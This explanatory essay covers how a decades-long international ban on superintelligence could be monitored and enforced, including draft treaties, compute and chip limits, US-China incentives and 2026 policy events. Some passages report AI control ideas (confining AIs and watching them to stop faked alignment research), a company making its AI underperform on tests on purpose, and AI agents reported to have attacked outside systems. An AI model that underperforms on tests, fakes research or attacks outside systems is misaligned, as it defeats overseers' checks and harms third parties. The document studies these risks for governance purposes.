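# Preventing other unaligned AI from being built during a long delay: monitoring, coordination and enforcement

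## What a long delay is for and what it must prevent

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several large companies say they aim to. Many researchers worry that the first superintelligence will be unaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour will not reliably match what its makers and the rest of humanity want. Some of the remedies they propose would take decades, and would come too late if anyone built an unaligned superintelligence in the meantime.

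Getting everyone else to hold off is a separate problem, closer to arms control than to computer science. It requires a ban, meaning a set of limits on AI development that stays in force for the whole delay, and a way to detect and stop violators. How demanding the ban must be depends first on how long the work done during the delay will take.

### Projects that need the time

The clearest purpose of a long delay is to allow time for alignment research, the search for methods that make an AI's goals match human ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to hold off superintelligence until that research succeeds, a delay of "potentially decades". The paper does not derive this figure, which is more a safety margin than a forecast. It argues that nobody knows how hard alignment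 is, and that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but might still be too short, so governments should prepare for a long halt and end it early if they can.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment and want to make researchers smarter. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an essay on the book's website, argues that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might learn to notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting wrong ideas to work. Many such people would then need "a significant number of years or decades" to solve alignment. The essay says they could not win a race against AI companies, so the race has to stop first.

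Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt) gives the most detailed durations. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that chance would produce about once in 10^12 births. The favoured route is to start a pregnancy from a cell whose genome carries many variants associated with intelligence. A later *FAQ* accepts that this route has a built-in delay of at least 15 or 20 years while the children grow up. Enhancing adults would probably take decades too, because nobody has a method that there is strong reason to expect to work, and each experiment would take months or years. With time added to develop the technology and for the enhanced people to do their research, the *FAQ*'s illustrations place success 40 or 50 years away.

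*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) argues that humans enhanced to IQs of 300 or more seem harder to align than AI. Yudkowsky and Soares have much smaller enhancements in mind, and expect modestly smarter people to keep ordinary human motives. Benson-Tilsen's target, equivalent to an IQ of about 205, falls between these two cases, so it is unclear which view applies.

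Whole brain emulation would copy a brain into a computer, reproducing its internal causal workings as well as its outputs. An emulated scientist could in principle run faster than a living one, and in several copies. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe large advances since 2008, including several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly brain. They also report that no method yet records more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at the resolution of single cells and single spikes, and estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Benson-Tilsen expects emulation to take longer than the genetic route. And tsvibt warns that a partial success could itself be a major and dangerous advance in AI. A ban that protected an emulation project might therefore also have to restrict it.

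The shortest of these undertakings is to develop AI itself slowly and under supervision. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes companies in several countries advancing together under an international deal and reaching superintelligence in 2040, roughly a decade after the deal begins.

### The basic argument

Whichever project one prefers, the case for preventing others from interrupting it runs as follows.

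1. The long project needs T years.
2. A single unaligned superintelligence, built anywhere during that time, defeats it.
3. Unless something prevents them, others will build one within T years.
4. So prevention must cover everyone who could build one, for all of T.

In practice the ban has to cover more than unaligned systems. Nobody can yet show in advance that a superintelligence would be aligned, so a ban on only unaligned ones would be unenforceable. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous, either. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* concludes from this that prevention essentially means stopping AI research and development, though others would allow much more.

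The length of the delay matters because small yearly risks accumulate. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that somebody builds an unaligned superintelligence. The chance that the project survives T years is then (1 − h)^T. Benson-Tilsen uses the same formula for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI with the fluid intelligence to take over the world soon after its creation. At 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without AGI is about 13 percent. For a ban to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 30 years, h must stay below about 0.35 percent a year. A constant h is a simplification, and probably an optimistic one, since building the forbidden system tends to get easier with time.

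The most serious objection to the first premise is that AI itself could do the alignment research and make T short. OpenAI's former Superalignment team had this aim, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team pursues it now. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while systems strong enough to solve it pose more of the danger at issue. They also doubt that early systems will be aligned or controllable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their website, If Anyone Builds It, that people have no set of known right answers for training an AI to do alignment work, and no way to tell whether the proposal it produces is safe.

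The AI Futures Project takes a position in between. Its plan would use AIs at about the level of the best human experts and keep them in guarded data centres, where people and other AIs watch what they do. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the safety case rests on confining the AIs, not on trusting them, and that an early task is to get them to do honest alignment research instead of faking it. The disagreement is about whether AI can be good enough for the hard part of alignment and still weak enough to contain, which no experiment has settled. Even if it can, the project would take about ten years and an outsider could ruin it, so the premise still holds with a smaller T.

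People disagree about the second premise partly because they disagree about probability. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents, drawn from leading AI conferences, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The question didn't separate aligned from unaligned systems, so the answers reflect researchers' worry about the whole transition more than their views on what one unaligned superintelligence would do. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction is already enough to justify a halt. Other critics would rely on defence, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. The reply is that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that defence may lag for a time even where it eventually wins.

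The dispute over the third premise is about dates. When the AI Futures Project announced its scenario, it put superintelligence in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments took no decisive action. Benson-Tilsen rejects this kind of confidence, arguing in the *FAQ* that current AIs gained most of their skill by copying what humans had already worked out, and that they remain poor at forming good new concepts. AI's solutions to famous open problems in mathematics during 2026 make the claim about new concepts harder to maintain. But the argument hardly depends on early dates if the project lasts decades. Benson-Tilsen's illustrative probability of 5 percent a year already makes arrival within 14 years more likely than not.

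### How chips and algorithms produce an AI

A modern AI model consists of weights, up to trillions of numbers that together determine its behaviour. Training sets or changes those numbers. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training a leading model takes a very large installation, but running it takes far less hardware, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file. A ban is therefore much easier to enforce before somebody trains a dangerous model than after.

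A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that computers perform to train it. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plain-language guide to the draft treaty, notes that about 30 models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, had used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

Most of this work runs on specialised chips. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which cost around $30,000 in 2025. Computing capacity is often measured in "H100-equivalents" so that different chips can be counted together. An H100 performs up to roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At half that rate, a thousand H100s complete 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, while sixteen would need four years. A hundred thousand running for three months supply about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Large-scale training therefore takes either many chips or a long time,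 which is why most proposals for a ban start by finding and counting chips. This is easier because the supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one of the key machines used in their production.

Algorithms, the methods by which a developer turns computing into capability, are the other ingredient. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed has fallen about threefold each year. A limit on computing alone therefore becomes less effective over time, and algorithmic ideas are much harder to count than chips.

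### Two worked-out proposals

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, the MIRI agreement, under which the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing toward superintelligence while leaving existing models in use. The treaty caps the training compute of new models, requires owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, tracks new chips from the factory onward, and restricts research that would make AI more capable or compliance harder to verify. An Executive Council, which at first includes only the two leading countries, decides by consensus. A technical body under it handles monitoring and inspections, and the two countries also use their own intelligence services to check on each other. The treaty allows sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, targeted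 cyber or military action. It has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues think it would have been technically sufficient if adopted when they wrote it, but say the political will did not exist.

Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, also begins with a deal between the United States and China, in 2029. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate nearly all existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Development then resumes under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. Companies must make their AI research public, which lets dozens of them catch up with the leaders. The plan provides for destroying the computing capacity if the deal collapses. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling at the level of top human experts while AIs of that level work on alignment, and superintelligence follows around 2040.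 The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will follow it. The group contrasts Plan A with other plans, including Plan S, a complete halt to more capable AI.

### Starting late

The MIRI agreement was meant to bring about a halt before anyone created AGI able to automate AI research. In 2025 it reported that some large technology companies claimed AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies and did a growing share of their research, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Coding is only part of research, and Benson-Tilsen argues that the most important advances never depended on it, but AI is now closer to automating AI research than it was when the agreement was written.

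Delay makes prevention harder in several ways that reinforce one another. Companies keep making chips and installing them at more sites, so inspectors have more to find. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a violator needs. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that number falls to a ninth in two years. Governments that come to see AI as a strategic asset may build secret facilities, which Scher and colleagues thought unlikely to exist on a large scale in 2025. Once someone has trained a model that can do much of AI research by itself, limiting training is no longer enough. The model could look for algorithms that make up for scarce hardware, so inspectors would also have to control inference, which is more invasive.

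Waiting may make governments more willing to act. In Alexander's account of *Introducing Plan A*, the US government seeks a deal only after several alarming advances, and MIRI likewise lists a crisis or near miss among the events that might move states to act. The evidence most likely to persuade governments would then come from systems that have already made a ban harder to enforce. As a partial solution, *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that governments not yet convinced of the danger could start tracking AI chips internationally now to keep the option of a ban open.

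## Which countries and companies must take part, and why they might

A ban does not need the consent of every country, because most have no company near the front of AI development and few of the chips that training requires. It does need to cover every actor that could otherwise build a superintelligence before the long project ends. An actor is covered if it accepts the ban's limits and lets others check on it, or if the ban keeps it from getting the chips, people or time it needs to finish.

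Which countries and companies must take part depends on how long the delay lasts. A country that would need 15 years to build a superintelligence is no threat to a five-year delay, but it could ruin a 30-year one.

Companies do most AI development, but governments have to be the parties to a ban. A company that promises to stop cannot keep its researchers from joining a rival, and it has no right to inspect its competitors. A government can restrict every company on its territory, including any founded later.

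### How much time a partial halt would buy

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in "a couple of years". These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the point where the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues call the remaining distance to superintelligence unclear. If the follower then kept to the leaders' old pace, the halt would delay superintelligence by however long the follower took to catch up.

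Evidence from 2026 supports the six-month figure, at least for models. Estimates in *2028* (2026), a May policy paper by the AI developer Anthropic, place the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In late October, Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) still put the American research lead at a few months.

The gap in chips is much wider. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing capacity as China. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese developers have stayed close anyway. Anthropic says this is because they have talented researchers, get around US export controls and use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

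Distillation helps a follower catch up, but not overtake. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would run out of stronger models to copy and would have to advance with their own computing. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing capacity of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. If American companies stopped two years short of superintelligence, a Chinese company that took six months to catch up and then worked at the slower speed would get there after about 4.3 years. The halt would delay superintelligence by about 2.3 years, rather than just the six months needed to catch up.

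China could shorten that time by pooling its chips in one national project, a possibility Parrack also considers. Both sources also use the gap in chips to argue for a policy, Anthropic for tighter export controls and Parrack for a US slowdown. But even on their figures, if superintelligence is only a few years away, a halt by the US alone gains a few years, not decades.

China also has a reason to want checks. The United States has nine tenths of the two countries' combined AI computing power, so a secret American project could finish sooner than a secret Chinese one.

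The estimate of a couple of years for the rest of the world assumes that nobody enforces the halt there. In a post about countries that stay outside its agreement, MIRI argues that a coalition could lengthen this period by cutting those countries off from chips. Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the US. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would therefore have to take part whether or not they develop leading models. MIRI expects chips already outside the coalition to wear out or become obsolete. It accepts that outsiders might eventually make up for scarce chips with better algorithms, but thinks a country with little computing would need many years to do so. That may not be long enough for a project lasting 30 years.

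### The proposed coalition

The MIRI agreement puts the US and China in charge because most leading AI development happens there, and because Scher and colleagues think the two together could bring in nearly every other state. Its Executive Council can later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. The technical body under the Council can adjust limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous, and the change stands for 30 days unless the Council objects. The Council works by consensus, so either country can block a decision aimed at itself. The agreement therefore depends heavily on the intelligence work that it allows each country to do separately.

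MIRI proposes using both rewards and pressure to bring in other countries. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and cover part of their costs. The founders would pay for much of the monitoring early on, when it is most expensive. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The coalition would try hardest to recruit countries that already own many chips. MIRI thinks the coalition has a good chance of recruiting them, since most depend heavily on trade with the US, China or both.

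A country outside the ban can weaken it without building anything dangerous itself. MIRI lists several ways:

- A member could secretly move its research there.
- Researchers could emigrate there, and because few people can advance the leading systems, even a handful would matter.
- Companies there, free of the cost of compliance, could undercut companies in member states, which would then lobby their governments to leave or never join.

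The agreement would give members a duty not to assist banned research, so they would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip it in any country. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to work on safer subjects, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire. A member that wanted to withdraw would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large chip clusters.

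MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that seek forbidden weapons. The North Korean example is worrying because the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has survived a nuclear-armed North Korea, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it.

Plan A also expects other countries to follow the two leaders. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says their deal binds "by extension the rest of the world".

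To explain why rivals might take part, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. MIRI grants that the comparison is imperfect, because superintelligence is not an external enemy and the threat is not yet clear. Another difference is that a government may hope to control the superintelligence it builds, while Britain and the Soviet Union could not hope to control a victorious German army. MIRI acknowledges that this prospect will attract some powerful actors whatever the risk, and concludes that the coalition must make building superintelligence impossible, not just unattractive.

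### When keeping the agreement pays

An invented example shows when a government would keep its word. Two countries have agreed to halt, and each values a lasting mutual halt at 40. Racing in secret and winning alone would be worth 100, but a solo race has a 20 percent chance of disaster, which is worth zero. If the other country detects the cheating, it stops the project in time and the cheating country gains nothing.

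A country that is certain to escape detection can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80 from cheating, twice the halt's value of 40. If the chance of detection is d, the expected value of cheating falls to 80(1 − d), which is still more than 40 whenever d is below 50 percent.

Without verification, each country would gain by cheating and knows that its rival would too, so they end up in a race even if both would have preferred the halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies.

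The detection rate needed depends on how dangerous a government thinks the race is. If p is the chance of disaster, the threshold is d = 1 − 40/(100(1 − p)), which gives the following values.

| Chance that a solo race ends in disaster | Detection needed to make cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% or more | none |

So the more likely a leader thinks disaster is, the less verification is needed to deter cheating. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 60 percent has no reason to cheat even without inspections, while one who sees no danger will comply only if the chance of getting caught is at least 60 percent. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. A leader who applied those odds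 to racing alone would comply only if the chance of detection were at least 56 percent at the low estimate, or 47 percent at the high one.

Each country cares about how its rival sees the danger. MIRI imagines that either the US or China is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other is less sure. Inspections of the less certain country would then matter more.

If a government counts disaster as a loss of 100, because extinction is far worse than getting caught, the threshold drops from 50 to 33 percent. If it fears a one-in-four chance that its rival will cheat unseen and win, the halt is worth only 30 to it, and the threshold rises to 62.5 percent if the value of its own cheating is unchanged. Good verification therefore both deters a country from cheating and reassures it that its rival won't cheat.

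The value of the halt also varies. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a sudden halt could be very costly for the US. Plan A reduces that cost by letting AI development continue under supervision. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the scenario, the economy still grows enormously during the slowdown. If compliance were worth 60 instead of 40, a 25 percent chance of detection would be enough. But inspectors would then have to tell permitted development from forbidden development, which is harder than checking that all development has stopped.

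### Objections in Washington

Under both proposals, the US would give up an advantage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would cede the American lead in AI and that inspections might leak sensitive information. Under Plan A, the US would share control of new chips and the results of its AI research, which now help keep it ahead.

Some readers of Plan A thought this was politically impossible or undesirable. One, responding to a critique in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, highlighted the objection that the plan would empower China and asked how a deal could preserve the current balance of power. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, asked which American president could make such a deal, given that only Nixon could have opened relations with China. Policy specialists have also recommended more limited cooperation. *How the US and China can cooperate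 to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) advises the two governments to exchange technical practices, avoid anything like an arms-control deal and keep export controls out of the talks.

Others object to parity in principle. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. It also argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic believes that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China would go better from that position. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit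 the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he says that if they slow by more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

A lead of 12 to 24 months allows at most that much time for caution. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it for alignment. But a project that needs decades can't rely on such a short lead, and can succeed only if China joins the ban.

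Parrack replies to the worry about the lead by arguing that the US would lose little by slowing down. Safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months through forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. A research lead is also fragile, because a foreign state could catch up overnight by stealing a model's weights. The US advantage in chips is more durable. If China used half its computing for research, the US could match that and still have about 17 times as much computing left for everything else as China would.

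This reasoning suits a moderate slowdown better than a ban. Parrack argues that the US can slow down safely because it would keep its advantage in chips. But in negotiations over a long halt, China would have strong reason to ask for limits on that advantage.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. Bauschard says Amodei does not explain which capabilities a lead must cover, how large it must be, or why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the US would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those, and asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. A larger American lead might make China more willing to negotiate, since China would have less hope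 of winning the race, but it would also give the US less reason to stop.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside companies and data centres could make large unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. If so, the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

### What China has said and done

China's conduct in 2026 gives little sign that it is preparing to halt AI development. In July, Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported that China had spent the year closing the gap with the US, building a rival body for AI governance and betting on open-source models. In September, Berkowitz found no alarm in China like that spreading among American AI companies.

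Chinese authorities have their own worries about American AI. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would allow surveillance. It also describes a fear among China's leaders that the US could use advanced models to attack Chinese networks. China already reviews AI models before release to control what they generate, and the article says it could easily adapt this system to restrict models on safety grounds. China may therefore find it easier than the US to impose limits at home, though other countries would still need proof that it was enforcing them on state projects.

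Opinion among Chinese specialists is more varied. Anthropic sees growing concern about safety among researchers in China's AI companies and policy institutions, though it says only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated pause recognised that the plan could work only if both the US and China took part, but also treated the proposal as part of Anthropic's long-term positioning.

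The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI, but these contacts have not produced an official Chinese answer to the idea of a long halt. A 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled, which MacCarthy and Schonander blame on a poor match between political and technical delegates. The governments proposed a new dialogue on AI risk after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged them to discuss a slowdown at a session planned for September. That month, during a state visit, the White House announced steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would not require either country to restrict its AI.

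### Steps taken in 2026

In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (reported in Philstar, 2026). A real pause would need leading companies in several countries, above all the US and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, called this an unprecedented regime of arms control that might be imperative but would be hard to achieve.

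In July employees of the leading companies published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the early support. By August 4 the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it that day in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The letter warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some employees went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (quoted by Axios).

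Pressure on the companies grew in early September. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators behind three AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing. On September 12 Amodei published the essay proposing a slower pace, partly because OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer. Berkowitz reported that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction within nine hours.

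Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators access similar to its employees'. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other leaders backed the general idea but did not settle what "slow" would mean. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that the proposal was a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, named competition, profit and Trump's opposition as the main obstacles.

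Antitrust law is another obstacle to a joint slowdown by companies, because it restricts agreements among competitors to limit output, and a slowdown can look like one. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A slowdown required by law would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be following a rule rather than an agreement with its rivals. This is a further reason for governments to be the parties to a ban.

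The US government chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

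By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had called for laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. But it opposed a ban, describing stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The commitments of 2026 fall far short of sufficient coverage. They bind no Chinese developer and leave the American signatories free to keep advancing.

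The year's most direct work on bringing China in was *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on November 24 (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on past cooperation between the two countries to study how each could check the other's commitments, and how to turn broad goals into specific claims that an outsider can test. Some of their methods rely on human oversight, some on technical proofs and some on computing infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say that some of these methods are more developed than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as talks with governments and industry.

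## Which AI work would be forbidden

Inspectors could not directly enforce even a ban on every superintelligence, aligned or not. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test a system for that ability. A ban therefore needs a proxy that inspectors can measure early enough to stop the work and that tracks the danger reasonably well.

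Under the MIRI agreement, other countries would also presume that anyone developing AI beyond the agreed limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence, whatever the developer says. An older draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) forbids AGI and superintelligence outright and also caps training compute. The ban states the treaty's purpose, but inspectors can check compliance only with the cap.

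### Three things a ban could measure

Training compute is the easiest of the stand-ins to measure in advance. A developer can estimate it before starting, and outsiders can work out an upper bound from the number of chips and how long they run. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) both used compute thresholds.

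*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using training compute only as a first filter. A compute threshold wrongly catches some large models that pose little danger, perhaps including a big weather model, and it misses dangerous small models. It misses more of them as training methods improve. A regulator can closely examine the models a filter catches, but under a ban nobody closely examines models below the threshold.

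Tested capability is closer than compute to what people fear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, argues that capability thresholds are more directly linked to hazards than compute is, and are currently easier to measure than risk. But they can fail to account for how people will use a system after its release, and they miss any ability that testers fail to draw out. They also wrongly include a strong model that its owner keeps secured for safety research.

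Companies might also cheat on the tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests measuring models with a combined benchmark score that includes some private tests, which are harder to game. It warns that a company could deliberately make its AI underperform on tests of AI research. It argues that auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on such tasks and by checking the company's research for signs of sabotaged results.

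The main drawback of basing a ban on testing is that a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and by then it may already be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they conclude that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do. A proposal by the advocacy group PauseAI (2024) covers any general AI that has more than 10^12 parameters (weights), uses more than 10^25 FLOP in training or has expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's. The last criterion requires the kind of prediction that Scher and colleagues think nobody can make confidently.

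A rule about activity forbids a type of work, such as training new models, regardless of size or skill. The simplest version, which the AI Futures Project suggests as a stopgap for the US, would require AI companies to use all their computing to serve customers. It would be fairly simple to enforce, and nobody would have to agree on a numerical limit. But it would also stop harmless training, and it wouldn't stop companies from preparing for the end of the pause by generating training data and making inference more efficient.

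Milder versions would restrict how companies do research. One would let them use an AI model for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes another, which would cap the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification, says that such broad totals are probably not enough to prevent covert development. It argues that inspectors can learn little about compliance from either a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference.

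The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below, for example, 1 percent a month. The group calls even this level enormously high, and proposes it for a US slowdown in which China might keep racing. It is too high for a long delay, because a single company that ran at the limit for ten years would have about a 70 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A delay lasting decades would need a far lower limit, and probably no one could estimate risks that small.

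### The limits in the MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement relies mainly on training compute, and uses tests and activity rules to cover some of the gaps. Its main limits are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires approval and monitoring.
- Training below 10^22 FLOP requires neither.
- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into a model that existed before the agreement.
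- Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity must be in a monitored facility.

To train a model in the middle range, a developer would first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. The US and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. MIRI made this procedure stricter over time. In an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an application was approved automatically if the agency neither ruled on it nor asked for more time within 30 days.

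The chip limit supports the compute limits by making a large hidden run very slow. At reduced numerical precision, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. If half of that capacity does useful work, sixteen chips complete 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years, or four years at the higher precision assumed earlier. The table extends the calculation to some existing models, using compute estimates that Scher and colleagues cite.

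| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval needed above this | 7 days |
| 10^23 | Most further training allowed for an older model | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 | Most training allowed for a new model | 2 years |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6 years |
| 5 × 10^24 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 10 years |
| 10^25 | Exceeded by GPT-4 and about 30 models by 2025 | 20 years |

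Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the chip rule by accident. A lower limit would be safer but harder to police. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives eight chips, half the proposed limit, as clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to that number.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low by the standards of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with more than ten times that much compute, and a hundred thousand H100s running for three months would use about 400 times as much. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods will make future models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than models trained with the same compute in 2025. They also point out that treaties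 have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

### What each plan would still allow

Under the MIRI agreement, people could keep using existing AI services, and companies could keep making and running AI chips under supervision. Miotti's draft is stricter, forbidding countries to possess or use systems above 10^24 FLOP as well as to develop them. Read literally, this would outlaw GPT-4.

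Most narrow AI, meaning AI built for a specific kind of task, would stay legal. The MIRI agreement encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular jobs. Its technical body could permit training above 10^24 FLOP for uses such as self-driving cars, or for safety evaluations. PauseAI also exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

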